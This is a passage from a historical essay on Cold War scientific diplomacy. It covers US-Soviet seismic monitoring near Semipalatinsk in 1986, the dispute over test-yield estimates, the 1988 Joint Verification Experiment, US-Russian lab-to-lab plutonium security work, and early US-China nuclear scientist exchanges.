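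In Sverdlovsk, visitors would have measured the very thing the Soviets were hiding, and escorts and listening devices could not have protected it. The refusal to let Meselson go there was therefore informative, though not conclusive, since the Soviet army might also have kept foreigners away from a lawful defensive laboratory. But Ellis's stay shows that the city was not closed to every foreigner, and much of the later evidence came from homes, a cemetery and the pathologists' own notes, none of which required entering the laboratory. An honest government could have allowed that much. The Soviets instead offered Meselson a conversation in Moscow, which should have counted against their account, and he seems to have given this too little weight.

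The objection does show that these two cases can't separate the effect of independent measurement from the effect of having nothing to hide, because the T-3 visit had both and the doctors' tour had neither. Separating them requires a case in which foreigners set up their own instruments next to something the host's military wanted to keep secret, as American seismologists did in 1986.

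## American seismometers near the Soviet test site, 1986

In July 1986 a team of American seismologists set up instruments about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Militaries closely guard information about their weapons tests, and the American government suspected that some explosions at this site had broken a treaty. The seismologists came under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group that wanted to end nuclear testing. The two governments had not negotiated the visit.

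The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union had still not ratified it by 1986, but both said they had kept to it since 1976. American presidents from Eisenhower to Carter had also sought a ban on all tests, and their main obstacle was how to verify one. Reagan opposed a complete ban. On 30 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop testing for the rest of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviets had just finished testing a new generation of warheads, that America still had its own to test, and that nobody could verify a moratorium.

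### From Copenhagen to an agreement

The scientists who arranged the visit already knew each other. In 1983 Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles, and a committee of the Soviet Academy wrote to ask whether American scientists still thought such defences were a bad idea. The letter reached the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group chaired by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. That November he and his colleagues went to Moscow for talks. Their host was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, who ran the Soviet fusion programme as Artsimovich had before him and had often visited the fusion laboratory at Princeton. Von Hippel (2013) writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the Americans did not yet know how close Velikhov was to Gorbachev.

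In October 1985 Velikhov and von Hippel attended a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that, since Washington had no interest in a verified moratorium, some private organisation might like to check that the Soviets weren't testing. The contact was unplanned, although Velikhov had probably thought about it beforehand. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) quotes Velikhov's contribution to the conference volume, in which he proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and added that it would need nobody's permission.

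The later contacts were planned. Von Hippel looked for interested groups in the West, and in April 1986 he suggested to Velikhov that they invite them to a workshop, which was held in Moscow the next month with three candidates. One was Jack Evernden, a seismologist from the US Geological Survey, but the Reagan administration was unlikely to let a government agency take part. Another was Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group that would take part only if the United States joined the moratorium. That left the NRDC, whose physicist Thomas Cochran proposed jointly run stations around both countries' test sites. Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado had already designed a similar system for the parliamentarians, so several people could fairly claim credit for the idea.

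Cochran made his proposal on 22 May. Velikhov, who had just returned from Chernobyl, where he had received a large dose of radiation, sought his government's approval over the weekend. He and Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, signed the agreement on 28 May.

### Three stations in Kazakhstan

The NRDC had one month to begin. It raised about $1 million in three weeks, and DeWind's connections in the Reagan administration helped it obtain an export licence for the instruments in little more than a week. According to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987), the American team reached Moscow on 4 July and set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk, on 9 July. Stations at Bayanaul and Karasu were added by the end of August.

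The Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow ran the stations with the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and the University of Nevada. Soviet staff lived at the sites, and pairs of American seismologists took turns in Kazakhstan. The stations started with portable seismometers on the surface, most on loan from Scripps. Meanwhile, Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into granite to shield more sensitive instruments from wind and surface noise.

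The borehole instruments recorded ground vibrations of up to 100 hertz, well above the range seismologists normally use to study earthquakes. Small explosions are easier to pick out at high frequencies. In September 1979, a seismic array in Norway had recorded a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan at the same time as a distant earthquake. Only the earthquake was visible between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the explosion stood out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Von Hippel showed this record to Gorbachev in July 1986. (Von Hippel described the explosion as chemical in 2013 and as nuclear in 2026.) NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) claimed that the borehole instruments would detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site.

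The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and American nuclear tests in Nevada. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) includes an early recording of a magnitude 4.6 event on 21 July 1986, some 626 kilometres from Karkaralinsk. The signal was still clear at 30 hertz, the upper limit of the portable equipment. This mattered because Archambeau, Evernden and a colleague had argued that 25 such stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 elsewhere could detect violations of a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the tester muffled the explosion in a large cavern. Their argument assumed that high-frequency waves travel well through Soviet rock, and the first data fitted that assumption.

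When the American team arrived, Moscow had not decided whether the stations could run during Soviet tests. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he expected them to be allowed to, but after the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test to shut down and seal the instruments. An official came back the day after the test, but the American team often had trouble getting to the stations to restart the instruments. By April, the instruments had been off for about half the time since testing resumed.

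Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because the aim was to show that scientists could detect secret tests, and Moscow now gave the NRDC formal notice of each test in advance. He had a point, since the stations could still detect an unannounced test when they were running. While the moratorium lasted, the invitation was a credible signal that Soviet testing had really stopped, because a government planning secret tests would have been foolish to invite sensitive foreign instruments so close. The shutdowns weakened that signal by letting the Soviet military host the instruments and still keep the size of its announced tests secret.

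### From magnitude to kilotons

The secret was the yield, the energy that a test releases. An explosion sends out compression waves, or P-waves, through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure their amplitude at distant stations, correct it for distance and take the logarithm, which gives the magnitude $m$. For a well-contained test in hard rock, the magnitude depends on the yield $Y$ in kilotons roughly as

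$$m = a + b\log_{10} Y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Y = 10^{(m-a)/b}$$

Seismologists estimate the coefficients $a$ and $b$ from explosions of known yield, and the values differ from place to place. Nevada's test site lies in a geologically active region where the upper mantle absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is more stable and absorbs less of that energy, so an explosion of the same yield registers a higher magnitude there.

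Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give $a = 4.45$ and $b = 0.75$ for Semipalatinsk, and $a = 3.92$ and $b = 0.81$ for Nevada. For a test of magnitude 6.1, the two sets of coefficients give

$$Y_{\text{Kazakhstan}} = 10^{(6.1-4.45)/0.75} = 10^{2.20} \approx 158 \text{ kilotons}$$

$$Y_{\text{Nevada}} = 10^{(6.1-3.92)/0.81} = 10^{2.69} \approx 491 \text{ kilotons}$$

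An analyst who used the Nevada coefficients for a Soviet test would estimate a yield more than three times the limit. With the Kazakh coefficients, the estimate is only 8 kilotons over. That excess means very little, because a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit at Semipalatinsk should register a magnitude of 6.08, and an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports slightly different coefficients, 4.45 and 0.77 for Kazakhstan and 3.87 and 0.86 for Nevada. The same test would then have an estimated yield of about 139 kilotons with the Kazakh coefficients, which is inside the limit, and 392 kilotons with the Nevada ones.

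Magnitude also depends on how well the explosion is contained. In September 1987 the American and Soviet teams set off three chemical charges in Kazakhstan to calibrate their stations. The two 9-ton charges registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. The third was 20 tons, but it blew out of the ground and registered only 2.7.

### The charge of cheating

Reagan said in March 1983 that there was every reason to believe the Soviets had broken the treaty many times, and in January 1984 he told Congress that some of their tests were likely violations. The highest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk had risen from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 in later years. Seismologists did not publish the Kazakh coefficients until 1992, so officials had to use the Nevada curve and subtract a correction for the difference in geology. Whether the tests appeared to exceed the limit depended heavily on the size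 of that correction.

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that in 1977 the government settled on a magnitude correction of 0.2. This lowers a magnitude of 6.1 to 5.9, which is about 278 kilotons on Khalturin and colleagues' Nevada coefficients, still nearly twice the limit. Evernden and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst, argued for a correction of 0.45, which gives 137 kilotons, below the limit.

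Supporters of the charge distrusted any correction. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation accused the Carter administration of introducing this one to avoid a confrontation with Moscow, and so of excusing tests of about 300 kilotons. The suspicion was understandable, because the change turned apparent violations into compliance. But seismologists could check the correction using surface waves, whose strength depends much less on deep geology. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984) did so in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* and confirmed a large difference between the test sites. P-wave travel times supported the same conclusion, and the official correction was, if anything, too small.

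The seismology fairly firmly rules out cheating by a factor of two or three, but it does not prove that every Soviet test was legal. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's estimates for the largest Soviet tests ran from 155 to 195 kilotons. They suspected small errors in the method and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no obvious reason to be lenient, had also found no evidence of cheating.

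The new stations could help settle the size of the correction even though they were switched off during Soviet tests. A P-wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, and the American government knew the yields of its own tests. By recording those tests in Kazakhstan, the seismologists could measure how much energy the route absorbed. Cochran said in April 1987 that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance. But official opinion had started to change before the stations existed. On 6 May 1986, three weeks before the NRDC signed its agreement, the geophysicist Paul Richards told a House subcommittee about a recent revision of the government's position. Evernden and Marsh had to guess at some words the censor had removed from his testimony, but if they guessed correctly, critics of the official correction were already winning the argument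 before the stations added their evidence.

### The American stations and the case against private diplomacy

The agreement also provided for three stations around the Nevada test site, and the partners eventually chose Deep Springs in California and Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help pick the sites. The administration delayed their visas, then said they could see the proposed sites only if they first went to the Nevada test site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American device that estimates yield from the speed of the shock wave within a few tens of metres of the bomb.

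Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX, a method of measuring yields, and he wanted Moscow to accept it before he would ratify the 1974 treaty. According to *Test ban compliance* in *Science*, the reasoning was that distant seismometers could not measure yields accurately enough to verify the treaty's limit. Moscow objected that CORRTEX relied on what the host said about the rock and the position of the bomb, so it would fail if the host cheated. Moscow refused to let its seismologists go to see it, so they got seven days in the United States. In San Diego they chose the three sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. In February 1987 seismologists from the University of Nevada began recording at the sites without the Soviet seismologists.

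Officials defended the restriction by saying that the visitors did not represent the Soviet government, according to Cochran's account in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the whole project. The administration had a reasonable case. It was negotiating over verification, and a private group had just given Moscow an easier way to look open, on terms that protected the yields Washington most wanted to know. The NRDC was not neutral either. One of its stated aims was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, so it had chosen its conclusion before collecting any data. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to keep his distance from the group's politics and suspected that the Soviets' motives were not just scientific.

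The NRDC was not negotiating for anyone and could not bind the United States. It consulted the State Department often and offered to hand the project over to the government, and some officials quietly helped. The NRDC's views on nuclear weapons did not affect the seismic readings, and if the administration doubted the data, it could have sent its own seismologists. In February 1987 Velikhov invited experts from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories to Moscow to discuss both methods of measuring yield, but they did not attend. The visa condition looks mostly like an attempt to use young Soviet seismologists, who knew nothing about CORRTEX, to get a concession that their government had refused.

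The quarrel later eased. In April 1988 Soviet scientists at Deep Springs recorded a conventional blast 130 miles away in Nevada. "The Soviets are watching," Velikhov told the American observers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. Later that year the two governments measured each other's nuclear tests in an official Joint Verification Experiment.

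### What changed in Congress

The stations had a faster effect on Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets also held off. On 8 August 1986 Markey showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. The House voted that day to cut off funds for all but the smallest tests for a year, the first time it had passed a binding moratorium. The NRDC thought the project had persuaded important moderates, including Les Aspin, that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing.

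Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland, and American testing continued. Six years later Congress passed a law that restricted tests and required talks on a complete ban. President George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1992, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since that September. Von Hippel and colleagues present the law as the eventual result of the campaign that began in 1986. The two are connected, since the same idea went from a workshop to a bill to a statute. But by 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved and its last test was two years in the past, which must have won over many senators who had never looked at seismic data. The stations plausibly contributed to the American halt, but their effect is hard to separate from that of these other changes.

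### Had Gorbachev already decided?

On the Soviet side, the main argument against giving the scientists credit is that Gorbachev had made up his mind before they arrived. When he announced the moratorium in July 1985, he said that verification would not be an obstacle to a test ban. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) write in *An appreciation*, their tribute to Velikhov, that he told von Hippel in Copenhagen that the Soviet Union would be willing to let a foreign group put seismometers around the site. Velikhov was by then a close adviser to Gorbachev, so this sounds more like a government looking for a partner than one scientist's own idea. The approval he obtained over a weekend also suggests that the idea already had high-level support. According to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a news report from July 1986, he told reporters that the project was non-governmental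 only because Washington had not proposed to take part.

The opposing argument relies heavily on an anecdote. Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and many members disliked such one-sided openness. Gorbachev then asked Velikhov whether the work should go ahead. "Sorry boss," Velikhov remembered replying, "they are already here!" If this is accurate, the NRDC's speed saved the project. But von Hippel heard the story from Velikhov himself, and it makes Velikhov look rather good.

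A document from the Soviet archives suggests that this account is slightly too simple. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, the leaders of the Communist Party endorsed the scientists' agreement and promised government support for it. They acted on a memo of 25 June from six senior figures, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, so both ministers had backed a common position more than a week before the Americans landed. The party leaders also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations, as one would expect if they saw the project as good publicity. However, they approved the agreement six weeks after Velikhov had signed it, on the day the first station went up, and Moscow still had not settled what would happen during Soviet tests.

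Gorbachev had probably accepted the principle of foreign monitoring by the autumn of 1985, before anyone at the NRDC was involved, but had not settled its timing or terms. The scientists gave him a way to act on it while Washington refused to take part. They also made it harder to reverse, since expelling American seismologists would have been much more embarrassing than never inviting them. The arrangement survived the end of the moratorium and the quarrel over visas, though the military got the shutdowns it wanted. Velikhov and Cochran later used the same method to take American visitors to a disputed radar in Siberia and a nuclear-armed cruiser in the Black Sea.

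A prior decision by Gorbachev would have made the stations more informative to an American analyst in 1986, because they would then have reflected state policy and not just one physicist's enthusiasm. Such a decision counts only against the claim that the scientists changed his mind.

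## How a joint nuclear test led the weapons laboratories to cooperate

American and Soviet nuclear weapons designers had read each other's published physics for decades, but few had met before 1988. That year their governments sent them to each other's test sites to settle the dispute over yields that was holding up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. They settled it, and some also began discussing joint research, which was not part of their assignment. In 1994 their laboratories signed contracts to protect Russian plutonium from theft.

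The Joint Verification Experiment was an official project, unlike the private seismic stations in Kazakhstan. The two governments had begun talks on nuclear testing in Geneva in 1986. The Soviets wanted to measure yields with seismometers, and the Americans wanted to use CORRTEX. Don Eilers, a Los Alamos CORRTEX specialist on the American delegation, says the two sides mostly looked at each other across the table for a year and a half (*Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round table of the laboratory's participants, Los Alamos Science, 1996). In December 1987 the governments agreed to explode one device in each country and let both sides measure it. In a statement on the day of the first test, Reagan said the purpose was to agree on how to verify the treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

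### Two explosions and two ways to measure them

For CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole drilled next to the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses show how much cable is left at each instant, and so how far the shock has travelled. In the simplest textbook case, a very strong blast spreads from a point through uniform material of density $\rho$. If the shock has reached a distance $R$ after a time $t$, the yield $Y$ follows from

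$$Y \propto \frac{\rho R^5}{t^2}$$

A 2 per cent error in the distance between the bomb and the cable would change this estimate by about 10 per cent, so Moscow had good reason to object to relying on the host's figure. Real rock is more complicated than the textbook case, so the two teams took samples from the point of the explosion, measured how they behaved under shock, and built the results into a computer model. John Shaner, a shock-wave physicist at Los Alamos, remembered some apprehension that the American and Soviet models would disagree. When the teams compared their first rock measurements in July 1988, the results matched. An American quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* said the rock cores were the first Soviet geological data his side had ever seen.

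The Americans exploded their device, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. It cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to test the measuring equipment. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, sat in the control room opposite Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists. Hecker (2011) writes in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* that he hoped the bomb would work without exceeding 150 kilotons, while Mikhailov hoped his cable would work. The Soviet explosion, Shagan, followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to Eilers, the two sides' on-site measurements agreed well in both tests.

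Seismologists could now test their method on a Soviet explosion that both governments had measured at close range. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used calibration curves that predated the Soviet test to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons. Khalturin and colleagues' Nevada coefficients would have given an estimate of about 360 kilotons.

The 1990 protocol to the treaty kept both methods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists seismic and CORRTEX-type measurement for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, on-site inspection above 35 kilotons, and an exchange of data on the geology of the test sites. The protocol took until 1990 partly because a cable so close to a bomb can also pick up signals that reveal secrets about its design. Engineers from both countries worked together on devices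 to block those signals, which was a better solution than switching the instruments off, as the Soviet military had done in Kazakhstan. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. In 1992, a Russian team measured an American test called Junction under the new rules.

### Offers from the secret cities

The experiment kept weapons scientists from both countries together for months. Troy Wade, an American official involved in the negotiations, recalled in the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that the visitors made the Nevada workers tense and that both delegations included intelligence agents. Mikhailov brought two oscilloscopes that were faster than the agreement allowed and better than anything the Americans had. Eilers thought he did it to shake everybody up. Mikhailov also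 told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that the work would be harder now that he could put faces to them.

In the mess hall at the Nevada site, Vadim Simonenko, the Soviet specialist in charge of measurements, tried to persuade Hecker that the two countries should use underground explosions for joint scientific experiments. This contact counts as unplanned here because the governments had brought the two men together to verify a treaty. When the negotiators returned to Geneva, Simonenko and two colleagues spent most of an afternoon showing the Americans diagrams of possible experiments.

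Some of the relationships predated the joint test. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii both built generators that use explosives to compress magnetic fields to very high strengths. Fowler had known of Pavlovskii's work since 1965, and the Americans had copied one of Pavlovskii's generators from his publications before the two men met at a conference in Siberia in 1982. Pavlovskii later asked why they hadn't ordered one from him. In June 1989 he wrote to Fowler to suggest a joint programme. Fowler took the letter home but found he had no way to answer it.

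Pavlovskii worked at Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, in a closed city (now Sarov) that did not appear on Soviet maps. In August 1990 Shaner and three colleagues from Livermore, the second American design laboratory, visited the other Soviet weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. Scientists there gave them a list of thirteen topics for collaboration. That October Mikhailov invited the American treaty negotiators to Arzamas-16. He told them that he had needed two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy to arrange the visit and that he expected no visit in return.

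An invitation to a secret weapons city carried more risk for the Soviets than a friendly letter, which made it a stronger signal. It was also evidence of Soviet policy, since no scientist could have issued it alone. PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*, by a researcher on Hecker's history of the programme, says that the Soviet scientists made their proposals with official support. Their motives were less clear. Hecker concedes that the Americans suspected the Soviets of wanting intelligence. The Soviet scientists seem mostly to have wanted recognition after decades of secrecy, and the standing with their own government that a partnership with Los Alamos would bring.

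The US government did very little. The National Security Council demanded a plan for future visits, and in December 1990 Shaner drafted one that began with an exchange of laboratory directors. The Gulf War then occupied the council, and Los Alamos heard nothing for about nine months. In September 1991, just after the failed coup against Gorbachev, two scientists from Arzamas-16 came to a Moscow apartment to give Irv Lindemuth of Los Alamos a proposal for joint fusion research. It already had their director's signature and a blank for Hecker's. By the end of the year the Americans had received at least five letters, proposals or lists of topics, and their government had acted on none.

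### From the directors' visits to joint experiments

On 16 December 1991, with the Soviet Union about to dissolve, Energy Secretary James Watkins met the directors of his laboratories. President Bush was worried that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for Iran or Iraq, and Watkins asked what would keep the scientists at home. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, suggested going to ask them. Watkins agreed at once, and his chief of staff asked whether Hecker could leave before Christmas.

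The two Russian directors came to Livermore and Los Alamos in February 1992, for talks that Hecker remembers as formal and even suspicious. Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, flew to Arzamas-16 later that month. Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet bomb, met them on the tarmac and said, "I have been waiting 40 years for this." Eilers, whose group met Khariton in 1990, remembers him saying the same thing then. Khariton may well have said it both times, but most of this history rests on participants' memories.

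At Chelyabinsk-70 the scientists drafted a list of joint projects that ranged from basic physics to the control of nuclear materials. Watkins approved the physics almost immediately and sent everything else to a slow review by several departments. The physics had no budget, so Los Alamos used its discretionary research money. In June 1992 the director of Arzamas-16, Vladimir Belugin, told the visiting Americans that their countrymen only talked, and that this would be their last visit unless it produced results. By the end of that week the two sides had agreed on two sets of experiments, and they signed contracts in October. Los Alamos paid $100,000 to test a large generator at Arzamas-16 and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's machines, after spending nearly $300,000 to copy one in the early 1980s.

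Pavlovskii died in February 1993. That September the two laboratories ran their first joint experiment, at Arzamas-16, and the next month eight Russians came to Los Alamos to measure how strong a magnetic field a superconductor could withstand. *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, reports that an explosive generator for that work arrived by FedEx. The magnetic field experiments went on for fifteen years.

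### Plutonium that nobody had counted

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, states that the Soviet Union had produced about 1,200 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used in nuclear bombs. Soviet security relied on fences, soldiers and fear, which worked better against outsiders than against staff. Plants kept large amounts of paper records that nobody checked. Workers set aside plutonium left over from production runs in case of a later shortage, and over time people lost track of it.

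In late 1991 Congress set aside $400 million of Pentagon money to help secure the Soviet arsenal, in what became known as the Nunn–Lugar programme. The programme helped move warheads back to Russia, but officials at the new Ministry of Atomic Energy said they had their nuclear materials under control and declined the American government's help with them. When Hecker asked Russian scientists in February 1992 how they would find out whether any plutonium was missing, he got what he called a stony silence. Over the next two years, Russian specialists gradually told Los Alamos staff how bad the accounting was. In June 1994 Hecker asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin first said the punishment would be too severe, but admitted it was a problem when Hecker persisted.

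By then the Americans had approved a programme. In the spring of 1994 Charles Curtis, a new under secretary of energy, was harshly criticised at a congressional hearing over reports of stolen nuclear material. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC, who had proposed the seismic stations, was among those who had pressed for the hearing. Curtis met Hecker the next day. Hecker asked for $2 million for that year and perhaps $10 million for the next, and Curtis told him to go ahead. Steve Younger, who ran the joint physics experiments, telephoned Radi Il'kaev at Arzamas-16 to propose the work, and Moscow approved it within a weekend. Hecker signed the first contracts with three Russian institutes in June. By January 1995 a demonstration system at Arzamas-16 was using computers to track material and sound an alarm if anyone moved it.

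The first upgrades were badly needed. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, home of the T-3 tokamak, the visitors found that a reactor with a large stock of highly enriched uranium had a guard without a rifle and some windows without bars. By early 1996 the laboratory programme covered eight institutes of the atomic ministry, with two more to come. Its budget that year was $5 million, alongside $10 million for work with Russia's nuclear regulator and $30 million for a government programme at civilian institutes. The Energy Department had taken over the government programme from the Pentagon on the understanding that it would follow the laboratories' approach. In 1999 the department created a permanent office for the work, according to a follow-up GAO report also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

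### Would it have happened anyway?

The cooperation can easily be explained without the scientists' friendships. For three years the scientists exchanged visits and proposals and Washington did nothing, but when the Soviet Union fell apart, Washington responded within days. Watkins acted because he feared a brain drain. The Russians were so short of money that some at Arzamas-16 could not buy insulin for a diabetic child, and the United States paid for the cooperation. Joseph Pilat, a policy specialist at the Los Alamos round table, warned his colleagues against interpreting earlier events in light of later ones. He thought that Soviet scientists before the collapse had worked largely within a limited government agenda, and that policy really changed only with the failed coup.

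This explanation nearly accounts for the cooperation in physics. The United States, the European Union and Japan also funded an International Science and Technology Center, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Belugin thought it nearly worthless at first and preferred to deal with Los Alamos. But the centre began paying out substantial sums in 1994, months after the first joint experiments, and by 1996 the two Russian weapons laboratories were receiving a quarter to a third of the money. Without Fowler and Pavlovskii, the Russian physicists would probably have found other foreign partners a little later.

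The Soviet collapse makes it harder to explain the cooperation on nuclear materials. The Pentagon's programme to improve the security of these materials in Russia followed the same collapse and had far more money than the laboratories. It spent 1992 and 1993 in meetings, and work on its main project, a large storage site, stopped in December 1993. GAO, which had no stake in the laboratories' reputation, also found that American efforts on materials "got off to a slow start". The Russian ministry that had turned down the American government then agreed to the laboratories' proposal in a weekend. *Doomed to Cooperate* (Bunn, 2016), a review of the book of the same title edited by Hecker, attributes this breakthrough to trust built up in the joint research. Mikhailov, by then the minister, had a plaque from the 1988 experiment as the largest object on the trophy table in his office, and in Bunn's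 view he gave his scientists crucial political protection.

Still, other factors complicate the comparison. The Pentagon wanted to spend its money in the United States, while the laboratories paid Russian staff and bought Russian equipment, which any ministry short of cash would have preferred. Curtis was also under pressure from Congress to produce something quickly. Some of the personal trust came from the official channel, since Los Alamos materials specialists had met Il'kaev and his colleagues at a Pentagon planning meeting in Omaha in 1992. The witnesses are also partial, since Hecker ran Los Alamos and Bunn helped to shape the early cooperation. DeVolpi (2012), in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, objected to Hecker's account that the American weapons laboratories had systematically opposed such overtures during the Cold War.

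The cooperation probably required the Soviet collapse and certainly required American money. The relationships scientists formed at the test sites and afterwards seem to have determined how soon the work on securing nuclear materials began and how far into the Russian weapons complex it reached. Even a year or two of delay could have been serious, given how insecure the windows at the Kurchatov Institute were.

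The programme meets the definition of a durable signal. The US government learned from Russian scientists that their laboratories could not account for their plutonium and would accept help, and Curtis acted on this information through the channel the scientists had set up. The work continued through NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, both of which badly damaged US-Russian relations.

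The cooperation declined all the same. Russia let an agreement on warhead safety lapse in 2005 and told Washington in 2013 that it would not renew the legal framework for Nunn–Lugar projects. At the end of 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, officials held a ceremony outside Sarov to mark the end of the agreement on nuclear materials. Hecker had already written about the decline in 2011, blaming growing bureaucracy, tighter restrictions by the Russian security services, and the recovery of the Russian nuclear complex, which no longer needed the money. The last reason supports the sceptics, because cooperation declined even though the friendships remained. Il'kaev and the former director of Chelyabinsk-70 worked with Hecker on his history of the cooperation, until political tensions forced them to take their names off the English edition.

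## American and Chinese nuclear scientists, 1988 to 2019

China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964, but its weapons designers had almost no contact with Americans until the two governments normalised relations in 1979. By the late 1980s they were holding arms control talks with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and exchanging visits with the American weapons laboratories. The visits led to joint projects in the 1990s, which ended in 1999 after allegations of espionage. A semi-official dialogue on nuclear strategy ran from 2004 until 2019, when its American sponsor gave up on it.

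### The academies' dialogue and the test ban

The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. The committee began talks with Soviet scientists in 1981 and with Chinese scientists in 1988. Through the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, it met people from the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons, including Hu Side, who became head of CAEP in 1994.

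China had few arms control specialists. Even a decade later, its weapons institutes had much less technical experience in the field than the American laboratories, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). But a small community was forming, and many of its members had spent time with Americans. Du Xiangwan, a vice-president of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), knew Frank von Hippel and the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky from Pugwash. Li Bin, a physicist who directed the arms control division at CAEP's institute in Beijing, held fellowships at MIT and Princeton and founded the arms control programme at Tsinghua University.

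Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, is the best-known proponent of the view that foreign contacts changed Chinese arms control policy. His main example is the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996. The signature is puzzling because China had carried out only 45 or 46 tests, against 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States, and the treaty preserved that disadvantage. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that neither rewards nor threats explain the decision well, and that China's leaders cared how other governments would see them if they stayed out. On this view, dialogues like the academies' mattered because they helped produce Chinese experts who could explain the treaty and argue for it at home. That makes the scientists' influence indirect, since the pressure on China's image came mostly from other governments.

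A simpler explanation is that China signed once its weapons designers had the data they needed. In March 1994 Du told Hecker that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls hearing the same that October from scientists at CAEP's main site in Mianyang, who said the tests would make the warheads safer. This was partly true, as China claimed after its last test, on 29 July 1996, to have shown that it could use explosives hard to set off by accident. But Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since found that the tests of those years also proved the principles of smaller, lighter warheads, which later allowed China to build missiles that carry several warheads each.

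The official negotiations are another possible explanation. When they began in 1994, American and Chinese positions on verification and "peaceful" nuclear explosions looked irreconcilable (Medeiros 2001), and diplomats had to settle those differences whatever the scientists thought.

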